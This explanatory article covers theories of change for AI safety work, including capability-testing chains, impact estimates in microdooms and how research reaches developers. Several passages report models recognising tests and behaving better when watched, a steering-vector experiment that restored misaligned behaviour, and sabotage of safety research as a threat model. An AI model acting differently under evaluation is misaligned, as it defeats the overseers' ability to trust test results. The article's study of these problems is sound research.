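# Theories of Change for AI Safety Work

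## What a theory of change is

A theory of change sets out the steps by which an action should lead to an intended outcome, and the assumptions behind each step. Charities and governments use theories of change to plan programmes and to work out afterwards why a programme succeeded or failed. In AI safety, the field that tries to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, people use them to justify their choice of work, such as studying how AI models work internally instead of lobbying for a law, or taking a job at a company whose products they consider dangerous.

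### Origin and parts

The idea grew out of programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes work. In 1995 Carol Weiss argued in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* that every social programme rests on a theory of how it will work, though often nobody has written it down. Weiss wanted evaluators to write out the theory in fine detail, then track each assumption to see which ones failed, and where. In one example, she lists fifteen small steps between offering a job-training course to disadvantaged young people and seeing its graduates in steady work. Young people have to hear of the course, sign up and keep coming; trainers have to teach skills that employers want; jobs in those trades have to exist. The best such programmes, by her account, raised employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. An evaluator who looked only at that figure would know that the programme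 had disappointed, but not whether the trainers taught badly, the students dropped out or there were no local jobs.

TASO's *Theory of Change*, a briefing for evaluators, traces the full method to a 1990s roundtable on community change at the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation. The method has since become a planning tool as well. Planners work backwards from the final outcome, asking what would have to be in place just before it and repeating the question until they reach the present. They choose activities only after that. Taplin, Clark and colleagues (2013), in *Theory of Change Technical Papers*, contrast this with "so-that" reasoning. For example, a group decides to win more press coverage of uninsured children, so that the public becomes aware, so that politicians take an interest, so that policy changes, so that more children have insurance. Every step sounds plausible,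 but the group picked press coverage before asking what insuring children would take, perhaps because it is good at getting press coverage.

A complete theory of change has five parts. The final outcome is what people want for its own sake, which for AI safety is a world that gets through the arrival of powerful AI without a catastrophe. Intermediate goals are states of affairs that make the final outcome more likely, such as better security at AI companies. Activities don't qualify, so Taplin and colleagues count the immunisation of every child as an outcome but not handing out leaflets. Causal links connect the action to the intermediate goals and those goals to the final outcome. Each link rests on an assumption, either about why one thing leads to the next or about conditions outside the programme's control, such as the supply of jobs. The fifth part is the signs that would show whether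 a link is holding or failing. Taplin and colleagues recommend that each sign specify who or what will change, how many of them, how much and by when. "Policymakers will take AI risk more seriously" specifies only who will change.

A theory of change diagram can include an "accountability ceiling", a line above which an organisation does not hold itself responsible for outcomes. A job-training charity, for example, holds itself responsible for whether its graduates get jobs, but not for the city's poverty rate. In AI safety, the final outcome is above nearly every organisation's ceiling, which makes it tempting to report papers and meetings without examining the rest of the causal chain.

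### The risks at issue

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues other aims. Developers cannot yet rule this out, because models acquire their behaviour in training, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes the methods for steering that process as imperfect. In an AI takeover, misaligned systems gain control of the world against human wishes.

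Neither misuse nor concentration of power requires misalignment. In misuse, a person gets an obedient model to help with a cyberattack or a weapon. In concentration of power, a company, a government or a small faction uses AI to gain a degree of control over everyone else that courts, elections and rivals can no longer check. These risks therefore need different remedies from takeover. A breakthrough in alignment would greatly reduce the risk of takeover, but it might make concentration of power worse because it would give the faction a more reliable tool. Shevlane and colleagues call a risk extreme if it could cost tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or could badly disrupt the social and political order, for example by starting a war between states.

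Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability so far, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by greatly speeding up science. Takeoff is the period of rapid improvement once AI does most AI research, and it may be fast or slow. Timelines and takeoff matter because every step in a theory of change takes time. A doctoral programme for safety researchers is a poor plan for somebody who expects transformative AI in two years. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, treats differing views on such questions as the cruxes underlying different theories of action. Two careful people can therefore agree on every detail of a project and still disagree about whether it is worth doing,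 because they expect different timelines or a different takeoff.

### Neighbouring ideas

People often use "theory of change" loosely to mean a threat model, a forecast, a research agenda or a strategic vision. One example shows how these differ. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested how models behave when they help with safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that the tests were motivated by the worry that an AI research assistant inside a frontier developer might sabotage that research. That worry is a threat model, an account of how harm would come about. A forecast on the same subject would give the probability that AI does most of a developer's research by some date, without recommending any action. A research agenda would list open questions, such as how to recognise sabotage in code. A strategic vision would describe, at a high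 level, how the whole world could get safely through the arrival of powerful AI, perhaps by having closely supervised AI systems do the alignment work that humans are too slow to do. A theory of change for the institute would explain how its tests lead a developer to restrict its AI assistants, and why the restriction makes sabotage less likely.

Research agendas cause the most trouble, because answering a deep, unsolved question may not change what anyone does. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked interviewees which research direction or other activity would most reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire.

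### An example: testing for dangerous capabilities

Suppose a team wants to build a test for dangerous capabilities. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) works through such a case, starting with the decision the test should inform. Someone has to decide whether to allow the release of an AI system and fears that it would enable programmers with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure. From this threat model, the testers derive the capabilities the system would need to enable such an attack, then set a threshold above which they count a capability as dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues describe the rest of the chain, in which test results feed a risk assessment that informs decisions about training, release and security.

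| Link | Assumption | Sign that the link is failing |
|---|---|---|
| The team tests a dangerous model and gets a worrying result | The test brings out what the model can really do | After release, users find abilities that the testers missed |
| A decision-maker sees the result | Testers report bad news to someone with authority over the release | Results stay within the testing team or arrive after the launch |
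| The decision-maker changes the decision | The result outweighs commercial pressure | Models cross the threshold and launch on schedule, or the company moves the threshold |
| The changed decision lowers the risk | The danger came from this release, and the fix removes it | The model passes the old test and fails a new one, or a rival releases an equal model without safeguards |

The middle of this chain has occurred at least once. In September 2026, OpenAI slowed the rollout of a new model because, according to the company, tests had revealed concerning autonomous behaviours and the model needed stronger protections (Scripps News, *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed*, 2026).

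The beginning of the chain is weaker, because a test shows only what the testers can get the model to do. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Anyone who tested it before then would have underestimated it. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), by Apollo Research, which audits AI models for deception and other dangers, concludes that behavioural tests can at best prove that a model has dangerous capabilities, never that it lacks them. The chain therefore works only when a test finds a danger. A decision-maker who takes a clean result as proof of safety may release a model that a more cautious one would have held back.

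Some models can also tell a test from real use. Anthropic looked for this in the internal states of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the transcripts, the model scored high for treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a choice, compared with 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. These audits measure what a model tends to do, not what it can do, but a model that behaves differently under test might also conceal an ability. The post criticises Anthropic for disclosing little or nothing about how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes behaviour. Without that information, nobody can correct the results for it.

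A worrying result can mislead in the other direction too. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a large expert review, reports substantial uncertainty about how much weapons-related AI capabilities increase real-world risk, given the practical barriers to producing the weapons.

Whether bad news reaches the right person depends partly on who runs the test. A company's own auditors may go easy on a model because they do not want to slow their colleagues down. Apollo Research, itself an outside auditor, makes this point in favour of outside auditing, but concedes that an auditor with only a few large customers has a reason to please them.

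Somebody then has to act on the results. Apollo Research lists eight assumptions on which its theory depends, and one is that regulations will demand action after a concerning result. If recommendations do not lead to safer practice, it writes, "there is not much point in doing audits". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities and reaches the conclusion in its title. The paper covers only one version of one company's policy, and OpenAI did hold back a model the following year. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed that delay in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but objected that such choices should not rest solely on a company's voluntary process. A theory of change that relies on goodwill assumes that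 executives will choose delay again when delay costs more.

A delay lowers the risk only if something useful happens during it. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily address the cause. The work can even backfire. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a developer who sees a competitor's results may learn that it is falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. They add that techniques for drawing out a dangerous capability would help anyone who wanted to use that capability.

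A test may also do good by other routes. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes work with AI companies to strengthen their safeguards based on test findings, which involves no delay. Apollo Research hopes that striking results will persuade lawmakers. Weiss advised evaluators to follow several routes at once and to abandon one only when the evidence shows that its effects have faded away.

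### Why these chains are hard to check

Weiss observes that evaluators of stop-smoking programmes only count how many people quit, because earlier research has already shown that quitting improves health. AI safety has no such established link between intermediate results and the final outcome. An AI takeover would happen at most once, and probably nobody would be in a position to learn from it. So no data show whether a delayed release or a published audit helps prevent a takeover, and the case for counting either as progress is only as strong as the argument that it does.

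AI safety work also has no control group. *Methodological Lessons Learned from the Process* reports that control groups are very difficult to identify even for broad local initiatives against poverty. Evaluators of those initiatives can at least compare neighboring towns, but AI development has only one history. They therefore have to estimate the counterfactual impact of AI safety work, the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, largely by reasoning.

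Most effects also pass through other people's decisions. OpenAI attributes its delay to the tests, but fear of lawsuits or pressure from officials could also have contributed. An outside tester who wanted credit for such a delay would have to show that the company's own staff would not have found the same behaviour a week later. Weitzman and Silver, in *Facing the Challenge of Evaluating a Complex, Multi-Site Initiative*, note that some researchers question whether the theory-of-change approach can deal with rival explanations. That doubt seems right for the final outcome, but people can observe the early links. A team that wrote down in advance what failure would look like can notice within months that nobody with authority reads its reports. Weiss adds that unless a theory states both what it assumes and what it does not, it may be hard to agree on what would count against it. Some people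 go further and put numbers on the links, which forces a similar precision.

### The main routes

Theories of change in AI safety mostly follow one of five routes. Researchers look for alignment methods, build tests and train more researchers, assuming developers will use what they find. Communicators warn the public and officials, who can put pressure on developers or pass laws. Some people join or found frontier developers to influence the industry from inside. Others seek cooperation between companies or between governments, so that no one falls behind by being careful. Others try to slow development to gain time for the other work.

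In practice, one organization can combine these routes. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had delayed its next frontier model by six weeks and was urging the federal government to adopt pauses in AI training, which would also bind its competitors (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

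## Estimating how much an intervention would help

A donor with a million dollars or a graduate choosing a first job cannot follow all five routes and needs some idea of how much each would lower the risk. Nobody can measure that, so people estimate it by multiplying guesses together. The results vary enormously with the guesses, but some of the mistakes people make are avoidable arithmetic errors.

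### Counterfactual impact, marginal impact and expected value

Suppose a research institute has a vacancy. Ana, the best candidate, would finish ten useful studies there in five years, and the runner-up would finish nine. Ana's counterfactual impact from taking the post is one study, because the institute would have produced nine without her. Her impact is larger if the runner-up does safety research elsewhere that nobody would otherwise have done, and smaller if Ana gives up useful work to take the post.

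Marginal impact is the effect of adding a little more to what is already there, such as one more post or one more dollar. Suppose the institute's twenty researchers finish 300 studies in five years, an average of fifteen each. A twenty-first post would add only about ten, because the existing staff have already taken the most promising questions. A donor deciding whether to create the post should therefore use ten studies as the estimate. Ana is deciding whether to apply for a post that will exist anyway, so she should count only the one study she would add beyond what another hire would finish.

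An expected value is the sum of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If each study has a 2 percent chance of leading a developer to fix a dangerous flaw, Ana's extra study has an expected value of 0.02 fixes, though it will most likely lead to none.

We don't know how easily someone else could replace a safety researcher. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, looked for measurements, found none and chose to credit a newcomer with 30 percent of their output. Hazem had one piece of evidence that newcomers are not fully replaceable. At MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, applications grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people doing research grows only 1.25-fold. But that gap could equally mean that there are more good candidates than places, which would make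 each candidate easier to replace.

Estimating counterfactual impact can also lead to double counting. If a fix needs a researcher, a donor and a sympathetic executive, each can truthfully claim that it would not have happened without them, so adding up their impacts counts one fix three times. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) suggests shrinking an impact estimate in proportion to the number of people the impact depends on. This is a rough approximation of Shapley values, which credit each contributor with the average amount they add across every order in which the contributors could have joined.

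Thornley (2026) argues that the value of an action meant to prevent a catastrophe depends on the probability that the action averts it, which can be minute even when the catastrophe is likely. For example, nobody should pay a stranger to stop an earthquake by chanting, even if an earthquake is likely. Thornley thinks that one person's chance of making a difference in AI safety is well above the chanter's, but this needs a separate argument, because a high estimate of the danger does not show that one person can reduce it.

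### Multiplying along the chain

For a single project, the theory of change itself provides the structure of the estimate:

*Net effect* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ × *R* − *H*

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the first link holds, *p*₂ is the probability that the second holds given that the first does, and so on to the last link. *R* is the reduction in risk if every link holds, compared with no project. *H* is the expected harm, which is the sum of the probability of each way the project could do damage times the size of that damage.

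The probability of each step in the chain should be estimated given that the earlier steps succeeded. A company that gives testers full access to a model is probably also more willing than most to act on what they find. Multiplying the chance of a thorough test by the chance that an average company acts on bad news will therefore make the chain seem less likely to succeed than it is.

*R* and *H* are often measured in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The following example applies the formula to a test for dangerous capabilities, using invented numbers.

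| Term | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The test brings out a dangerous ability | 50% |
| The result reaches someone with authority over the release | 80% |
| That person changes the decision | 30% |
| The changed decision removes the danger | 50% |
| Risk reduction if all four links hold | 1,000 microdooms |
| Expected harm | 10 microdooms (a 2% chance of adding 500) |

The four probabilities multiply to 6 percent, which gives a benefit of 60 microdooms and a net effect of 50. If executives act on bad news 10 percent of the time instead of 30, the benefit drops to 20 and the net effect to 10, a fifth of the original estimate. If the figure for executives stays at 30 percent but the chance of harm is 6 percent instead of 2, the net effect is 30. With both changes it is minus 10, and the test does more harm than good. Present evidence cannot rule out either change. One delayed release at OpenAI, for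 example, is too little evidence to tell whether executives act on bad news 10 percent of the time or 30.

Harm also requires fewer links in the causal chain than benefit does. For example, a worrying report that executives ignore can still push a competitor into cutting corners. A long chain is therefore a bad sign, because each extra link lowers the expected benefit but may not lower the expected harm.

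A project that could help by a second route, such as persuading lawmakers, needs a second chain. Adding the two results is roughly right when both are small, but it overstates the total if both routes would prevent the same catastrophe.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The chain formula needs a definite project. People who want to compare whole problems, such as misaligned AI and engineered pandemics, more often use three factors:

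- *Importance* is the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
- *Tractability* is the percentage of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
- *Neglectedness* is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar represents.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. For example, if solving a problem completely would avert 100,000 microdooms, solving 1 percent of it would avert 1,000. Suppose a 1 percent increase in resources would solve 0.1 percent of the problem, and the world spends $200 million a year on it. An extra $1 million is then a 0.5 percent increase and would avert 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 microdooms.

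If the world already spent $2 billion, the answer would be 5. Neglectedness changes the answer because the framework assumes diminishing returns, usually following what Owen Cotton-Barratt calls the law of logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress in a field with many different problems. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, assumes that a doubling typically solves 10 percent of a problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in resources, to make the same progress. Kwa thinks that humanity could do better than that on most solvable problems if it spent a thousand times as much. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved completely by one doubling, and such problems are rare. So the tractability of most problems should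 be within a factor of ten of the typical value, while importance and neglectedness can vary far more.

On some problems, however, low past spending can mean that the next dollar will do very little. A comment on Kwa's post gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Early in the pandemic nobody had spent anything on them, but going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because no such sum could get doses to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Political work often has a threshold too. A campaign that has 20 of the 51 votes it needs may achieve nothing until it wins the last one. Many organisations also have increasing returns in their early years, when they have to set up an office and build a reputation before they can do much. Kwa adds problems that nobody has a plan for solving, such as teleportation.

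The way a problem is defined can distort an estimate more subtly. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (Vaintrob, 2025), a critique of back-of-the-envelope calculations that use the three factors, shows how redefining the problem can make any project look better. In one example, a plan would vaccinate 100 people. If the problem is redefined to include another 100,000 people who live in a war zone and are almost impossible to reach, importance rises about a thousandfold and neglectedness hardly changes. Anyone who trusts the rule that tractability varies by at most a hundredfold will then conclude that the plan is at least ten times as good, even though the money would still go to the same 100 people. Something similar happens by accident when someone measures the importance of "making AI go well" but counts only the spending of organisations with "AI safety" in their descriptions. Vaintrob also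 doubts that even unlimited spending on technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI agents close to zero, so an estimate for that research should count only the part of the risk it could remove.

Even careful users of the three factors skip steps. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) supposes an 80 percent chance that an AI aligned with human wishes would be good for animals and a 20 percent chance that it would be bad. Work on preventing the bad outcome receives much less than 20 percent of the funding that AI safety does, so Dickens concludes that it is the better use of an extra dollar. This follows only if money buys progress on the two problems at about the same rate. Dickens had warned in *Evaluation frameworks* (2016) that the three factors matter only as a guide to true marginal impact.

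### The logistic success curve

Whether more effort helps also depends on how likely success already is. If humanity is nearly certain to get through the arrival of powerful AI, there is little left to add, and if it is nearly certain to fail, a small improvement rarely changes the outcome. The logistic model puts this into a formula using odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 80 percent is 4 to 1, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The model assumes that every unit of effort *E* adds the same amount, *α*, to the log-odds of success. With *B* for the log-odds before any extra effort, the probability of success is

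*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*B* + *αE*))

and the gain from a little more effort is *αp*(1 − *p*). That expression is largest at *p* = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at either end. The table shows what happens when a piece of work improves the odds of success by a tenth.

| Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 21.57% | 1.57 |
| 50% | 52.38% | 2.38 |
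| 80% | 81.48% | 1.48 |
| 99% | 99.09% | 0.09 |

An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree on how good a piece of research is but disagree more than tenfold about how much it lowers the risk. One reason to expect a curve of this shape is that alignment may require research of a certain quality, and nobody knows where that threshold is or how close the field will come to it. If uncertainty about the field's eventual quality follows a logistic distribution, research that raises the expected quality by a fixed amount also raises the log-odds of reaching the threshold by a fixed amount, wherever the threshold is.

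An intervention can help much more in one case than in another even when success looks equally likely in both. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) compares two city councils, each with a 50 percent chance of passing a bill. Members of the first are undecided, while members of the second will follow the mayor, who has already decided, though the campaigners don't know which way. Lobbying members does much more to change the odds in the first council. In the model, someone who is unsure of the true value of *p* should replace *p*(1 − *p*) with its average, which equals *m*(1 − *m*) minus the variance of *p*, where *m* is the mean. If *p* is certain to be 50 percent, the average is 0.25. If *p* is equally likely to be 10 percent or 90 percent, the mean is the same but the variance is 0.16, so the average falls to 0.09 and the same effort achieves just over a third as much.

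Forethought applies this to the chance of flourishing, meaning that a civilisation which survives goes on to a future close to the best it could have. It finds that uncertainty about the true odds lowers the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60 percent. The reduction is smaller for work on survival, partly because near misses such as Cold War nuclear alarms give some evidence about how safe the world is. With these adjustments, work on survival looks about twice as promising relative to work on flourishing as it did before, though the paper describes this shift as small compared with the other uncertainties. Most of those are about *α*. A problem with a 1 percent chance of success is a good target if effort raises the odds a lot, but the formula can't be used to work out whether it does.

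### Prices in microdooms

Several people have tried to quantify how much AI safety work helps. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates the effect of one more career in the field under three models, all of which assume existential risk from AI is above 20 percent.

| Model | Assumed effect of the field | Microdooms averted by one career |
|---|---|---|
| Each newcomer adds less than the last | 20-point cut in risk with 100,000 people | 49 |
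| A tenth of the people do 90% of the good | 10-point cut already achieved by 350 people | 31 for the median person, 286 on average |
| Every newcomer adds the same | 10-point cut by growing from 350 people to 10,000 | 10 |

The estimate of 286 is the easiest to quote but the least useful. It is 10 percent divided by 350, so it measures the average impact of the people already in the field, and the next recruit will probably add less. A reader of *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (Taylor, 2022) raised the same objection, and thought that 500 people would achieve a lot more than half of what 1,000 would. The estimate of 49 allows for diminishing returns but is out of date. Hazem puts the field at about 1,100 people, and with that many the same formula gives roughly 16.

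The bigger weakness is that the models assume the field's total effect and merely divide it up. NunoSempere, who wrote the thresholds estimate some years before publishing it, also starts from the total, because the chance that one researcher's agenda is sound and goes on to avert a catastrophe is too small to have intuitions about. But NunoSempere puts the total at between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, while *Microdooms* assumes 10. The other inputs are a field of 300 to 10,000 people, who cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year each and have worked for three to seven years. The resulting cost is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point (100 microdooms), with a median of about $27 million, or $270,000 per microdoom. The mean is about $94 billion per basis point, because in a few scenarios the field has spent its money and achieved almost nothing. SoGive, which commissioned the work,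 suspected that the field had reduced risk by more than NunoSempere assumed.

Hazem's estimate shows how much a result can depend on a single input. Hazem starts from a 0.75 percent chance of AI catastrophe and assumes that each doubling of all safety research so far cuts that risk by a twentieth. A graduate who works for 3.6 years before transformative AI arrives adds 1.7 years of average-quality research to a stock of about 15,000 years. After the 30 percent adjustment for replaceability, and with 90 billion present and future people at stake, the career is worth as much as donating $13.6 million to charities that save a life for $4,000. Working backwards from that value gives about 0.04 microdooms, hundreds of times below the lowest figure in the table.

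Hazem had attributed the 0.75 percent estimate to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A month later, a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25 percent. Hazem had found the number with the help of an AI model and had probably not checked it. Since the result is proportional to the risk, the correction multiplies it by about 33, which raises the estimate for the career to a little over one microdoom. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

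The cost of averting a microdoom is different from the value of averting it. In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), the economist Charles Jones starts from the $10 million that the US government generally uses as the value of a life when it sets safety rules. Averting a one-in-a-million chance of death for each of some 340 million Americans would then be worth $3.4 billion. A funder should not pay close to that if the same reduction can be bought for $270,000. NunoSempere makes the point with headphones that are worth at least $6,000 to their owner but cost less than $500. The high valuation helps a funder decide whether to spend on AI safety or on malaria, but only the cost per microdoom matters when choosing between two AI safety projects.

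### False precision

Sceptics object that these estimates present opinion as measurement, which Vaintrob calls "conclusion-laundering". Errors multiply along a chain, and they rarely cancel, because someone who is optimistic about one link tends to be optimistic about all of them. Suppose each of the four probabilities in the capability test estimate was 50% too high. None would look unreasonable, but the true benefit would be about 12 microdooms instead of 60, and the net effect would be 2. A commenter on *Microdooms* notes that even GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities and gets much quicker feedback on its mistakes, does not take its own cost-effectiveness figures literally. Claire Zabel, commenting on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* in 2025, adds that AI changes so fast that each estimate soon goes out of date.

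The objection is right that nobody should treat the final figure as a measurement, but it is less persuasive as a reason to avoid numbers. The Samotsvety forecaster could correct Hazem because Hazem had written down 0.75 percent. If the post had only called catastrophe "unlikely but serious", the forecaster could not have spotted the mistake. Numbers also let anyone who compares *Microdooms* with NunoSempere's estimate see that much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what the field has achieved so far, and argue about those.

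Rough estimates can also identify extreme cases. NunoSempere proposes that funders readily accept anything that averts a basis point (0.01 percentage points) of existential risk for about $5.4 million or less, which is roughly what they would pay per basis point if they spent all their money and eliminated the risk entirely. They should refuse anything above about $3 billion per basis point, the cost of an imaginary project that employs tens of millions of people for decades to prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe. NunoSempere's range for ordinary technical safety research covers most of the space between those limits, so funders can use these methods to reject absurd proposals but not to rank reasonable ones. Vaintrob advises keeping the model simple, changing several inputs together as a pessimist or an optimist would, and checking the answer against an estimate built by a very different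 method.

### Whether the effect is good or bad

Worse, an intervention that is expected to help may do harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, replied to Hazem that having a large effect is easy and the only hard part is making it a good one. Yudkowsky thinks even worthless research does harm, because it takes up attention. Dickens replied that much past safety research probably made matters worse by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. According to another comment on Kwa's post, the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser has found almost every AI governance intervention he has looked into as likely to do harm as good.

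If that were literally true, and the harms were as large as the benefits, the expected value would be zero, however important human survival is. But the odds of good and harm are usually not even. In a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, a small alignment project has a 96.4 percent chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 70 percent chance that the effect is good. These figures are default settings that users can change, not findings. With them, the project does more good than harm on average unless the typical harm is more than 7/3 times the typical benefit. A project's supporters therefore have to estimate the sizes of the possible benefits and harms as well as their odds.

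A contributor to the discussion under *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* suspects that people who have built careers in AI safety, including the contributor, are biased towards believing that such work helps. This is a reason to have somebody outside the project estimate *H*. Dickens advises against starting a career in AI safety without a theory of how earlier work did harm and a plan for avoiding the same thing. NunoSempere suggests choosing work with little potential for damage, such as interpretability, the study of how models work internally. NunoSempere also considers the argument that the harm from drawing attention to AI has already happened, so new work adds little to it. That argument is stronger now that more than a billion people use AI, but it doesn't apply to research that makes models more capable.

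### The risks that remain

An intervention can fully succeed and still help less than its estimate implies, because a world that avoids one catastrophe may still suffer another. Suppose AI takeover has a 20 percent chance of happening and all other existential catastrophes together have a 10 percent chance, independently. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. Halving the risk of takeover raises that chance to 81 percent, a gain of nine percentage points, although takeover risk fell by ten. If the other catastrophes had a 50 percent chance, the gain would be only five points.

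The risks may not be independent either, since better alignment could also help a faction seize power. If halving the risk of takeover raised the other risks from 10 percent to 15, the chance of avoiding everything would be 76.5 percent, and half of the nine-point gain would be lost. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking one pathway lowers the risk from that pathway, but that claims about overall risk also require examining the alternative routes and the weaknesses they share.

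The choice of time period raises the same difficulty. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* points out that cutting risk across the whole future by one basis point achieves much more than cutting one century's risk by the same amount, since the danger may return in the next century. A commenter on *Microdooms* notes that two people can agree on how much a project lowers risk over a given period but differ by a factor of 100 on how many microdooms it averts, because one of them expects the dangerous period to be 100 times shorter.

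A risk can still be worth reducing when others exist, but *R* in the chain formula should be the change in total risk, and an estimate that covers only takeover should be labelled as such. The other risks also affect which projects look best. Forethought observes that when several things all have to go well, improving one helps only if the rest go well too, and advises people to plan as if they will. Someone choosing between two ways of preventing takeover should therefore lean towards the one that works better in a world where power stays dispersed and pandemics stay contained, even if the other would reduce the overall chance of takeover slightly more.

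## Research and the training of researchers

Research lowers risk only when somebody uses it. For example, an engineer at a frontier developer has to apply a new alignment method before it can reduce risk. A study of arms control may have no effect until ten years later, when a diplomat who has never read it takes up the subject and takes advice from the person who wrote it.

### Assets for later decisions

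In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe describes how research can influence decisions, which he calls the asset-decision model. Research produces assets, and people who later make important decisions draw on them. Those people could be AI researchers, chief executives, generals or heads of state. The assets could be technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, or competent, credible advisers.

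People who accept the model can still disagree about which assets matter. On the product model, research is valuable for the written answers it gives to specific questions. This model suits work on a well-defined problem, such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine, and Dafoe thinks researchers encourage it because grant applications reward a concrete story. The field-building model also counts what research does for the people involved. They become more competent, experts from other disciplines join them, people with thoughtful views on long-term risks gain authority, and junior researchers get training and jobs. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product.

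The argument for such a high figure rests on a comparison with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and sketched their political consequences, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried to agree on international control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, the technical details of making a bomb, and the personalities of Truman and Stalin. Nobody could have planned for that in 1913, or even in 1940. Dafoe predicts that any plan for the international control of AI made many years ahead will almost certainly fail too, but that people who have practised making such plans could adapt when the time came.

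The 80 percent is a personal estimate from someone who was then running a centre that trained governance researchers. The field-building model is also hard to prove wrong, since when a project answers no question, its supporters can always say it taught somebody something. Dafoe partly addresses this by advising funders to still choose projects for the quality of the research, as governments do when they fund basic science in the hope of producing skilled people and new businesses.

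How broad the field should be depends on where the danger comes from. If a single superintelligent system is likely to emerge soon from one of a few companies, the priority is to give those companies the best safety expertise and culture. If AI instead changes the world more as electricity did, shifting military power, labour markets and surveillance at once, many institutions will make the important decisions. The field would then need people who understand subjects such as nuclear deterrence and competition law. Dafoe gives weight to both views, so he favours a broad portfolio.

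### From a finding to a safer model

Technical research fits the product model better, because a developer can copy a method from a paper without hiring its author. This theory of change has four steps: researchers make a finding, someone turns it into a usable method, developers adopt the method, and the method keeps working as models get stronger.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) describes work by Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that got through three of the four. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. This was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one, not because it had become perfectly aligned. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a steering vector, a pattern in the model's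 internal activity that corresponds to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted the pattern, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8 percent. The method was easy to adopt because the researchers worked for the developer and were helping with an audit before release. Nobody knows whether it will work on much more capable models, and it can't be tested on models that don't exist yet. Researchers also have to rule out that the subtraction itself caused some of the bad behaviour.

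Unlearning has trouble at the second link. It is meant to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models to which other researchers had applied various unlearning methods. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at the benchmark scores would have thought the knowledge was gone.

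Researchers outside the companies have a harder time getting their methods adopted. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* starts from a question its staff often hear from AI researchers, which is what work they could do today that developers would find useful for the safety of future systems. Even if a method is sound, developers may choose another that takes less work. In a companion to its December 2025 post, Google DeepMind considers using a model's internal activity to influence its training, and notes that this would require significant changes to standard training software. Such methods also have to beat the "extremely strong baseline" of getting better data.

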